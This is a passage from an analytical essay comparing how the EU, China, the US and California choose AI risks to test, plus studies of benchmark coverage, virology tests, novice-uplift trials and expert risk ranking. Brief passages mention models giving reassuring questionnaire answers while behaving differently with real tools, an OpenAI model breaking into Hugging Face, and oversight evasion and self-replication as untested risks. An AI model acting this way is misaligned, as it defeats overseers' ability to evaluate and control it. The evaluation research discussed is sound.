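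The drafters also narrowed the definition of manipulation. Their first version included misinformation, loss of trust in the media, and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The final definition requires strategic distortion, so it would probably exclude a chatbot that gradually made everyone's opinions more alike without anyone intending it. The first draft also asked for advice on where to put AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent. The final text lists both among the examples for a company to consider in its own search for risks.

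The mandatory list got shorter, but the final text requires companies to look for risks beyond it and to explain to the AI Office how they did so. The first draft only allowed companies to identify other risks.

The final four risks almost exactly match the four categories on OpenAI's 2023 list, which had model autonomy instead of loss of control. The regulator's list therefore added little to what at least one company had already thought worth measuring. The one item the drafters removed, large-scale discrimination, would have added the most. The overlap doesn't prove that the drafters copied OpenAI, since the AI Act told them to take international approaches into account and many researchers were worried about the same dangers.

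### The dispute over fundamental rights

In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained to the Commission that the third draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The Act's wording supported their complaint, since its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and its preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. The second draft had also explained how discrimination could become systemic. If many companies build hiring or lending tools on one model, the tools may all inherit its bias, and many people could face the same unfair treatment with nowhere else to apply.

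The case for the shorter list also starts from the definition. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but even a fairly simple model can discriminate. Whether that discrimination is illegal often depends on the product someone builds with the model, which the model's developer may never see. Other EU laws already prohibit discrimination, and the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Evaluating a model for help with weapons requires scarce specialists, and a longer mandatory list could leave them too little time for that work.

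The argument from the definition is weaker than it looks, because the drafters included discrimination in December 2024 and omitted it from the final text in July 2025 under the same definition. The argument from other laws is also somewhat weaker now. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028.

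Fundamental rights are still part of the mandatory search, but the company that conducts the search also decides whether what it finds is systemic. A company that evaluates only what helps its business or what regulators demand, as one developer described to Reuel and colleagues, could easily conclude that its model's bias was a problem for its customers rather than a systemic risk. The Code already classifies the four specified risks as systemic. For bias, the AI Office could challenge the company's conclusion, but it would have to argue that the risk was systemic before it could argue about the test.

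### Whether popular benchmarks cover the list

After a regulator names a risk, someone still needs a way to test for it. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether popular benchmarks could provide one. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 benchmarks that these companies used. They chose five of them whose questions might be relevant to the Code, leaving out tests of pure coding or mathematics, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult academic questions. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. More than half come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and another 58,492 come from BBQ, a test of social bias. The other three benchmarks are Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA.

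The researchers used an AI model to label which of 13 capabilities and nine propensities, or behavioural tendencies, each question tested. The list was based on the Code. To choose the model, they had experts label 597 questions by hand and compared three models' labels with theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

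On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination (presenting false or unsupported information as fact), 31.2% for unreliable performance and 17.2% for bias. These shares overlap because one question can have several labels. In the whole collection, the judge found 31 questions on offensive cyber skills, 17 on CBRN and five on autonomy. It found none on evading human oversight, on self-replication or self-improvement, or on automating AI research.

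Prandi and colleagues then grouped the labels under the four specified risks. Harmful manipulation appeared to have excellent coverage, with 171,846 questions, or 88.2% of the total. Loss of control had 844 (0.4%), cyber offence 1,595 (0.8%) and CBRN 3,396 (1.7%).

The figure for manipulation is misleading. The researchers counted hallucination and bias as components of manipulation, and those two labels account for nearly all the questions. Only 642 questions test a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where the judge treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Whether a model gets the date of a treaty wrong has little to do with its ability to sway an election. The researchers also added up the counts for each label, so a question with two relevant labels may count twice.

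Some of the labels look doubtful too. The judge labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, which is odd for academic questions. These account for more than half of the CBRN total. The hand-labelled sample contained only 30 questions from that benchmark, too few to rule out a systematic mistake. The judge may also have missed some relevant questions in MMLU, which has whole subjects on virology and computer security. A looser reading of "CBRN" and "cyber" would have found more than 17 and 31 questions there, respectively.

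The zeros are more believable because these benchmarks mostly consist of questions with known answers, and such questions can hardly show whether a model would copy itself to another server or hide its actions from a supervisor.

However, the zeros apply only to these six benchmarks, most of which test general knowledge and reasoning. The longer list of 23 included SecureBio, which the researchers found in documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic but left out of the final six. They acknowledge that companies also commission specialised tests, often confidential, from organisations such as METR and Apollo. Anthropic's tests of virology and DNA screening and OpenAI's tests of AI self-improvement cover some of what the six lack. Prandi and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they suggest that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous abilities. Their study supports the narrower conclusion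 that a company cannot comply with the Code by running popular benchmarks.

The study also shows that the drafters did not choose risks for being easy to measure. Bias has 56,249 questions in the collection but is not on the mandatory list, while loss of control is on the list even though several of the abilities behind it have no questions. Under OpenAI's rules, a danger must be measurable before OpenAI will track it, whereas the Code lists a risk first and then requires the company to find a way to measure it. The Code's approach makes it harder to ignore a danger just because nobody has paid for a test, but it could also lead companies to use weak tests to satisfy the rule.

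### Choosing benchmarks to fit the list

A year later, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) started from the four risks and looked for benchmarks to match. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, they tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and published the results on a dashboard for non-specialists. They first linked each benchmark to particular harms, with help from the MIT Risk Repository database, and then linked each harm to one of the four risks. They kept the benchmarks from this larger map that they judged to give the clearest evidence.

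The table compares the two studies. The dashboard has 20 entries for the 19 benchmarks, and three of these are for information only and do not affect the scores.

| Specified risk | Questions counted by Prandi and colleagues | Of these, questions on the most direct capability | Dashboard entries (entries that affect the score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception | 11 (11) |
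| CBRN | 3,396 | 17 on CBRN | 3 (2) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 31 on offensive cyber skills | 5 (3) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research | 1 (1) |

Specialised public benchmarks exist for CBRN and cyber offence, but most of those on the dashboard measure whether a model agrees to help. One gives the model cybercrime and fraud jobs without the tools to carry them out, so it tests willingness alone. The Code also requires companies to measure what a model can do. The dashboard's only direct test of hazardous knowledge about weapons is among the entries that do not count towards the score. Users can adjust the scores for a model's general capability, but a general measure cannot show whether the model is good at, say, virology.

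For loss of control, the only benchmark is a multiple-choice questionnaire about the model's wishes, such as whether it seeks power or its own survival, and about its loyalty to humans over other AI systems. A model can choose the reassuring answer and behave differently when it has real tools, as OpenAI discovered with its long-running model. This collection therefore still doesn't fill most of the gap that Prandi and colleagues found.

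Manipulation again has the most tests, and again it is unclear how many belong there. One benchmark gives the model an unethical persuasion job and records whether it accepts, which is fairly close to the Code's definition. Others ask the model to rate political leaders, name a country's role models, or respond to statements from a mid-twentieth-century authoritarian personality scale. These measure the model's political leanings, and a model with authoritarian leanings might still be bad at persuading people. Three more entries present arguments for restricting human rights. The tests therefore cover fundamental rights again, now under manipulation, perhaps because no other category on the four-item list fit better.

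Emmerson and colleagues accept that their mapping involves judgement and that reasonable experts could disagree with it. One of their checks suggests that manipulation is the hardest category to define. They had an AI model reword the test items or place them in realistic scenarios, then asked a human reader whether each new version still tested the same harm. The reader said yes for 96% of the loss-of-control items but only 67% of the manipulation items. These figures are rough because there were only 24 pairs for each risk, but a category whose meaning changes so easily leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever picks the tasks.

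Neither study measures whether a model changes anyone's beliefs. OpenAI outlined tests of this kind in 2023, and a company could run them under the Code. The company could also run a test closer to the dashboard's questions about political leaders and call that an evaluation of harmful manipulation. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the test was good enough.

### Enforcement and revision

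The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to make changes (高). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The power to evaluate models could eventually shift the balance between regulator and company, because officials who run their own evaluations can also choose the tasks. But their resources are limited. The evaluation unit has 36 people to cover every major developer (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, but it still depends heavily on what companies tell it. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging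 Face, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55 of the Act, which requires evaluation. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, writes that supervision was cooperative in the first year, but that officials now expect a company either to have signed the Code or to be complying in some other way.

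The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the four risks. Meta refused to sign, so the Code's list does not bind it. It still has to assess systemic risks under the Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

A signatory can't remove a risk from the list the way OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework, but regulators can't easily add one either. The final safety chapter tells companies how to update their own frameworks but has no procedure for changing the four risks. The Act leaves that to a regular review by the AI Office and a board of member states. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs noted that the AI Office could encourage updates to address new systemic risks, but that companies would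 have to sign them. If a revised Code restored discrimination to the list, a company that objected could refuse to sign. The chairs also expected a formal European standard to replace the Code eventually, which would reopen the question of which risks belong on the list.

The AI Office has a quicker but weaker option, which is to publish a warning about a new danger. Signatories must consider relevant information from the office and its scientific panel of independent experts when they search for further risks, so they would all have to take the warning into account. Each would still decide for itself whether the danger was systemic.

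## Two governments compared: China's question bank and US federal testing

The EU tells companies which four risks to assess and leaves the choice of tests to them. China's government also tells companies how many questions to ask about each risk and what share of the answers must be acceptable. The US federal government has no comparable rule, but it tests some models itself under voluntary agreements. California defines catastrophic risk in law and lets each company decide how to assess it.

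### China's 31 risks

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, first set out the country's rules in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A company that files a generative AI service with regulators assesses it against these requirements and submits a report. In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect that November. It is mainly for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

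Both versions list essentially the same 31 risks, in five categories. Each company builds a bank of test questions that covers all of them.

| Category | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
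| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The whole bank should hold at least 2,000, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870. The company should also update the bank at least once a month.

Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the model's answers by hand. They also use software to check the answers to at least 1,000 questions. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

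The 17 risks with the larger minimum account for three quarters of the fixed questions. Nine of them are forms of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, belief, gender or age. The other eight include terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence, which most developers anywhere would want to test for. But the first three risks on the list are threats to the state: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security or harming the national image, and encouraging separatism. The minimum for danger to a person's physical or mental health is only 20 questions.

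The rules for keywords show the state's priorities more clearly. Companies need a library of keywords for filtering training data and checking answers. It must include at least 200 keywords for each risk to socialist core values and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but there is no minimum for the other 14 risks.

A company also needs 500 questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and at most 5% of a sample from the second. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot must talk about the political system in a way that the state accepts and cannot pass by avoiding politics.

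### How much the standard settles

The 90% rule applies to the whole sample, not to each risk. In a bank of 2,000, a risk with 50 questions supplies about 25 of the 1,000 that assessors draw. A model could fail all 25, answer everything else acceptably, and still score 97.5%, so the minimums guarantee only that each risk is tested.

Some of the numbers are also not binding. TC260's 2024 version requires companies to cover all 31 risks and reach 90%, but it only recommends the size of the bank, the minimum per risk and the monthly update, and these do not affect the overall verdict. The 2025 version keeps the 90% rule in its main text and puts the list of risks and the details of the question bank in appendices marked "for reference". CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete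 and how quickly they release models.

The companies write the questions themselves, and under the 2024 version of the standard they could either run the assessment or hire someone to do it. The standard sets no common level of difficulty, so two companies could both score 95% on very different tests. The 41 organisations that drafted the 2025 version include the AI companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

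### What China's standard says about severe dangers

The list of 31 risks doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. A company could put questions about weapons under terrorism or national security, but it doesn't have to. In the general provisions of the 2024 version, TC260 told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy or modify itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test questions for these dangers, and the passage is missing from the main text of the 2025 version.

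The format would be a poor test of such dangers anyway, because written answers show little about what a model can do with real tools. A 90% pass mark may be reasonable for offensive remarks, but it would be far too low for instructions on making a nerve agent.

Later Chinese frameworks cover more of these risks. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The laboratory, which had helped draft the 2024 requirements, then tested models for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, autonomous AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. The list resembles those of Western developers and includes the persuasion tests that OpenAI had just dropped. In September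 2025 TC260 published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control. Both frameworks are guidance. Chinese researchers were testing for severe dangers, but the state had not added those tests to the assessment that companies submit.

### What the US centre tests, and on whose orders

The American testing body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, quoted his complaint that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was renamed again in 2026, and NIST's official description of it is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation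 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

According to NIST, the centre should concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also examines the AI systems of America's adversaries for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence". The same small office that looks for dangers in American models also has a commercial duty to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help the US dominate international standards.

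The White House also told NIST, in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to identify risks. Anyone can still test for bias, but the instruction gives companies an official excuse to stop.

Under the same plan, the centre was to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. At the end of September 2025, the centre published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Most of it concerned ability and security, but it also measured how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives from the party. DeepSeek's models did so about four times as often as the American ones. NIST has since listed assessments of another DeepSeek model and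 of two models from Z.ai, another Chinese company.

The two governments test some of the same behaviour but score it in opposite ways. Under a Chinese standard that DeepSeek helped draft, a model fails if it encourages separatism, and an answer about Taiwan that passes could count as a misleading narrative under the American test. The tests are not equivalent, because the American one counts inaccurate or misleading claims, whereas a true statement can break the Chinese standard if it harms the country's national image. The American test's weakness is that it covers only Chinese government propaganda, so it cannot show whether a model repeats misleading claims made by the US government. The White House removed misinformation from the general list of risks but kept it as a reason to test foreign models.

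The centre tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. The centre also gets help building tests. When the data company Scale AI asked which area of national security to start with, the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts then prepared 600 questions about procedures that have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tried them on about 30 models and found that the models usually answered even when they recognised a question could be dangerous. As in China, the government chose the subject and a company produced the questions, but no developer has to pass this test.

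It has become less clear who directs the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The story's claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too strong, since NIST lists an assessment of a model released in mid-August and new draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do harm. But Congress began asking in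 August why reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped appearing.

### The unpublished White House framework

In June 2026, President Trump set up a separate process for cyber capabilities with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order calls for classified benchmarks of these capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This is voluntary, because the order authorises no mandatory licensing or clearance.

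The order also called for a voluntary framework to govern this cooperation. On 4 August officials went through a draft with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported a planned exemption for lower-cost "open" models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The government finalised the framework in August but had not released it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

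Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for a technology as important as AI. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and the allegation that the framework could hide manipulation and corruption. However, a White House official said in Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that the companies understand what the framework requires.

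Secrecy makes sense for the test questions. Publishing cyber tasks could help attackers, and Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which makes their scores unreliable. But the government could still publish the categories, the exemptions and the reasons for them. TC260 published its full list of 31 risks without publishing a question bank.

The framework may also be less voluntary than it sounds. According to Forlini, the government imposed export controls in June that effectively took two Anthropic models off the market, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. Developers who know this could happen have a strong reason to cooperate, even though outsiders cannot see what the government is asking for.

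### California writes a definition

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a frontier model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
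- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same figures for deaths and damage.

The law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. Each company chooses its own tests and thresholds, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that because companies have much of the expertise, the law leaves them to design their practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

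This approach keeps up with new testing methods better than a fixed question bank would, but a company with a vague framework makes few commitments it can be held to. The definition also omits manipulation, which signatories of the EU's Code must assess, and its requirement of a single incident excludes harm that builds up slowly across many users.

### What a mandate gains and what it carries

A Chinese company could not easily drop a subject the way OpenAI dropped persuasion. If it deleted gender discrimination from its question bank, the bank would no longer match the standard, and the company would have to explain this in its filing. The mandate also applies to its competitors, so a company that takes a subject seriously doesn't spend money that its rivals save. US federal testing has neither advantage, because a company that dislikes a test can decline to take part. Curi reports that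 the White House would prefer the industry to find ways to police itself.

The same mandate makes every company's tests reflect the Chinese government's interests. A chatbot that gives a flattering and incomplete account of an official's misconduct may well pass, because the 31 risks do not include hiding the government's failings. The government has no reason to add a test for this, even though some people need that information. Federal testing imposes less on American developers, but political interests also affect which topics NIST drops, which countries' models the centre examines and which results it publishes.

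Governments can reply that setting priorities is their job, since technical expertise gives nobody special authority to rank one harm above another. An elected government at least answers to the public. This defence works well for SB 53, which legislators passed openly and can amend, and which anyone can read. It also covers some choices that critics dislike, such as testing chemistry first or taking climate change out of a guide to AI risks, because voters who disagree can elect a different administration.

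The defence does not cover the unpublished framework, because voters cannot judge priorities they are not allowed to see. Winning an election gives a government the authority to choose which dangers to measure, but not to change the results. The defence is weakest when a test protects the government from criticism, since voters can hold a government to account only if they can learn about its mistakes.

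China's leaders do not face competitive national elections, so they cannot use this defence. They can point to other sources of legitimacy, such as the drafters' expertise and the publication of drafts of both versions before the final texts. But a Chinese citizen who thinks a chatbot should be free to criticise the Party has no vote that could change the list. People abroad who use American models are in a similar position, since they can't vote in California or US federal elections.

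## Experts choose: tests of dangerous biology

A government or a company can list biological weapons as a danger, but it needs biologists to design the test. They write the questions, decide which answers are correct, and take the tests themselves so that evaluators can compare a model's score with an expert's. Much of this work comes from one nonprofit, SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics. Every automated biology test in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released alongside a new open model, either came from SecureBio and its partners or used SecureBio's figures for how well experts do.

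### A test written by virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) measures how well a person or a model can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. According to Chow, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC consulted virologists to make it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that the original version had 322 questions. According to eWeek, the designers wanted difficult questions that covered essential laboratory knowledge, had answers checked by experts, and used images of realistic laboratory situations. They left out explicitly hazardous material. A revised version from July 2026 has 279 questions, which virologists again wrote and reviewed.

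In the usual format, each question lists four to ten statements. To get any credit, a person or model must select every true statement and no false ones, so a random guess succeeds at most about once in sixteen tries. Virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists.

The virologists' average was low partly because the questions were selected to be difficult. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare strong models, because a test that every model passes cannot distinguish between them. But it also means the questions cover problems that trouble trained virologists. A beginner would get stuck much earlier, on things no virologist would consider hard, such as which materials to order or whether a dish of cells looks healthy.

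The best score on the test's text-only questions more than quadrupled between models released in late 2022 and those released by April 2025, according to *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025). The virology test on which Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 58% appears to be the same test, since the experts' average is identical. When models did worse than experts, a company could cite their scores as evidence that its model was not dangerous. A member of the team behind a later laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), points out that companies can no longer do this with most biology benchmarks. But a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, because it measures the model's answers, not what a person could do with them.

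### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

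The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a virus used in gene therapy as a stand-in. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know each participant's group.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

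Most of the smaller measures favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but far less than one might expect from a model that outscores most virologists.

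### Why the test and the trial disagree

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices on-screen problems from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. AI raised the novices' scores on the virology questions from 5.1% to 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts without AI. The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question while the experts had 15 to 30. Only ten people, with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology and film, took part in this portion of the study.

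The models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so their age cannot explain why AI helped so much more in the on-screen test. Zhang and colleagues gave each novice a question that an expert had already worded, whereas participants in the laboratory had to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know how to follow it up. The models also often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video teaches a manual technique better than text does.

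The virologists therefore chose questions that are hard for virologists, and a model's success on them does not necessarily predict what a novice can do with its help. The test may still be a good measure of how much a model could help someone with laboratory training. The trial did not examine that danger, and METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run.

However, the trial does not prove that AI made no difference. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The confidence interval for the main result extends from a success rate in the AI group about one quarter of the internet group's to one 2.6 times as high. The participants may also have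 used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. A determined attacker could spend longer learning how to get good advice.

The results are also getting old, because AI companies launched four frontier models while the trial was still running. Reflection AI's report describes a newer but much smaller trial, in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open model. Both models score at least 50% on the text-only questions of the revised virology test, more than twice the experts' 21.1%. But 17 of the 20 participants got zero for their plans.

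Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The zeros suggest that most people got little from five hours with either model, but one participant using Kimi K3 scored 56, which is the kind of result a safety team should worry about. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it cannot show whether the high score came from the model or from that person's own ability. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, either. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published two years earlier, had called for experiments with clear control variables and realistic conditions.

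Companies are unlikely to run a full trial for every model. METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for making the Virology Capabilities Test. The trial also took a team of four more than a year, far longer than developers have before a release. The METR post proposes running trials about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean, while companies continue to use benchmarks for each release. This arrangement would work less well for open models like Beam, because a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

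### How a panel ranks risks

Virologists can write good questions about viruses, but someone still has to decide how much of an evaluation suite to give to biology rather than to other risks, such as hacking or manipulation. A panel of experts could help decide. In ordinary meetings, people tend to follow the most senior or confident speaker, so in structured elicitation each expert makes an independent estimate before any discussion. In the Delphi method, the organisers then share the estimates and reasons with the panel anonymously, and the experts can revise their estimates over several rounds. Organisers can also ask questions whose answers they know or will soon learn, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them.

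The organisers also need a rule for combining the estimates they collect. Suppose five experts give two risks scores out of 100 for how much testing effort each deserves. For risk X they give 60, 5, 5, 5 and 5. For risk Y, all five give 12. The mean is 16 for X and 12 for Y, so X comes first. The median, or middle score, is 5 for X and 12 for Y, so Y comes first. If the budget covers only one of the two, the choice between mean and median determines which risk is tested.

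The argument for the mean is that the expert who gave 60 may know about a route to disaster that the other four have missed, and ignoring that warning could be catastrophic. The argument for the median is that one expert may be wrong or have an interest in the result. When the other four give X 5 points each, a single expert can push it above Y under the mean by giving it more than 40, but no score from that expert can do so under the median.

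A third option is to weight the experts by their past accuracy. In this example, X stays ahead as long as the expert who gave 60 holds more than about 13% of the total weight. With equal weights, each of the five experts would hold 20%. A Delphi round might help more than any formula, because the expert would have to explain the 60 and the others could judge the explanation.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. In three rounds between September and November 2025, they assessed 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The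 researchers then averaged the answers.

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments add no new safeguards, and compares them with the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean probability of catastrophe by 2030 | Among the EU's four? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-copying | 3.49 | 21.5% | Spread across all four |
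| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | Mostly, under CBRN and cyber offence |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | No, but an example for companies' own search |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | No, unless it is strategic |

The top three risks have the same average severity to two decimal places, so their order means very little. The ranking also depends on the measure. Competition ranks above concentration of power on severity but below it on the probability of catastrophe. The researchers also asked all the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most, and overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with twentieth on severity.

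The probabilities may also have a version of the problem in the worked example. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and a mean can obscur​e that disagreement. They defend their approach by arguing that asking for a single category would have discarded each expert's uncertainty.

The study ranks risks, not tests. A race between companies may be among the greatest dangers, but no test of a single model could reveal it. The experts also did not judge how easy each risk would be to reduce. A team designing an evaluation suite could use the ranking to decide which dangers deserve attention, but would then have to work out which of them a test could detect.

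### Who counts as an expert

Delphi panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI research or policy, or at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. They chose which of the 24 risks they understood well enough to assess, so between 34 and 163 experts assessed each risk. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Some volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may well be more worried about them than their colleagues are.

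The panel judged AI users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable to nearly all of the risks, but exposure to a harm did not qualify anyone to join. That is defensible for estimating how likely a harm is, but harder to defend for judging how much it matters. The scale treated a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and the global collapse of democracy as the same level of harm, and technical knowledge cannot establish that they are equally bad.

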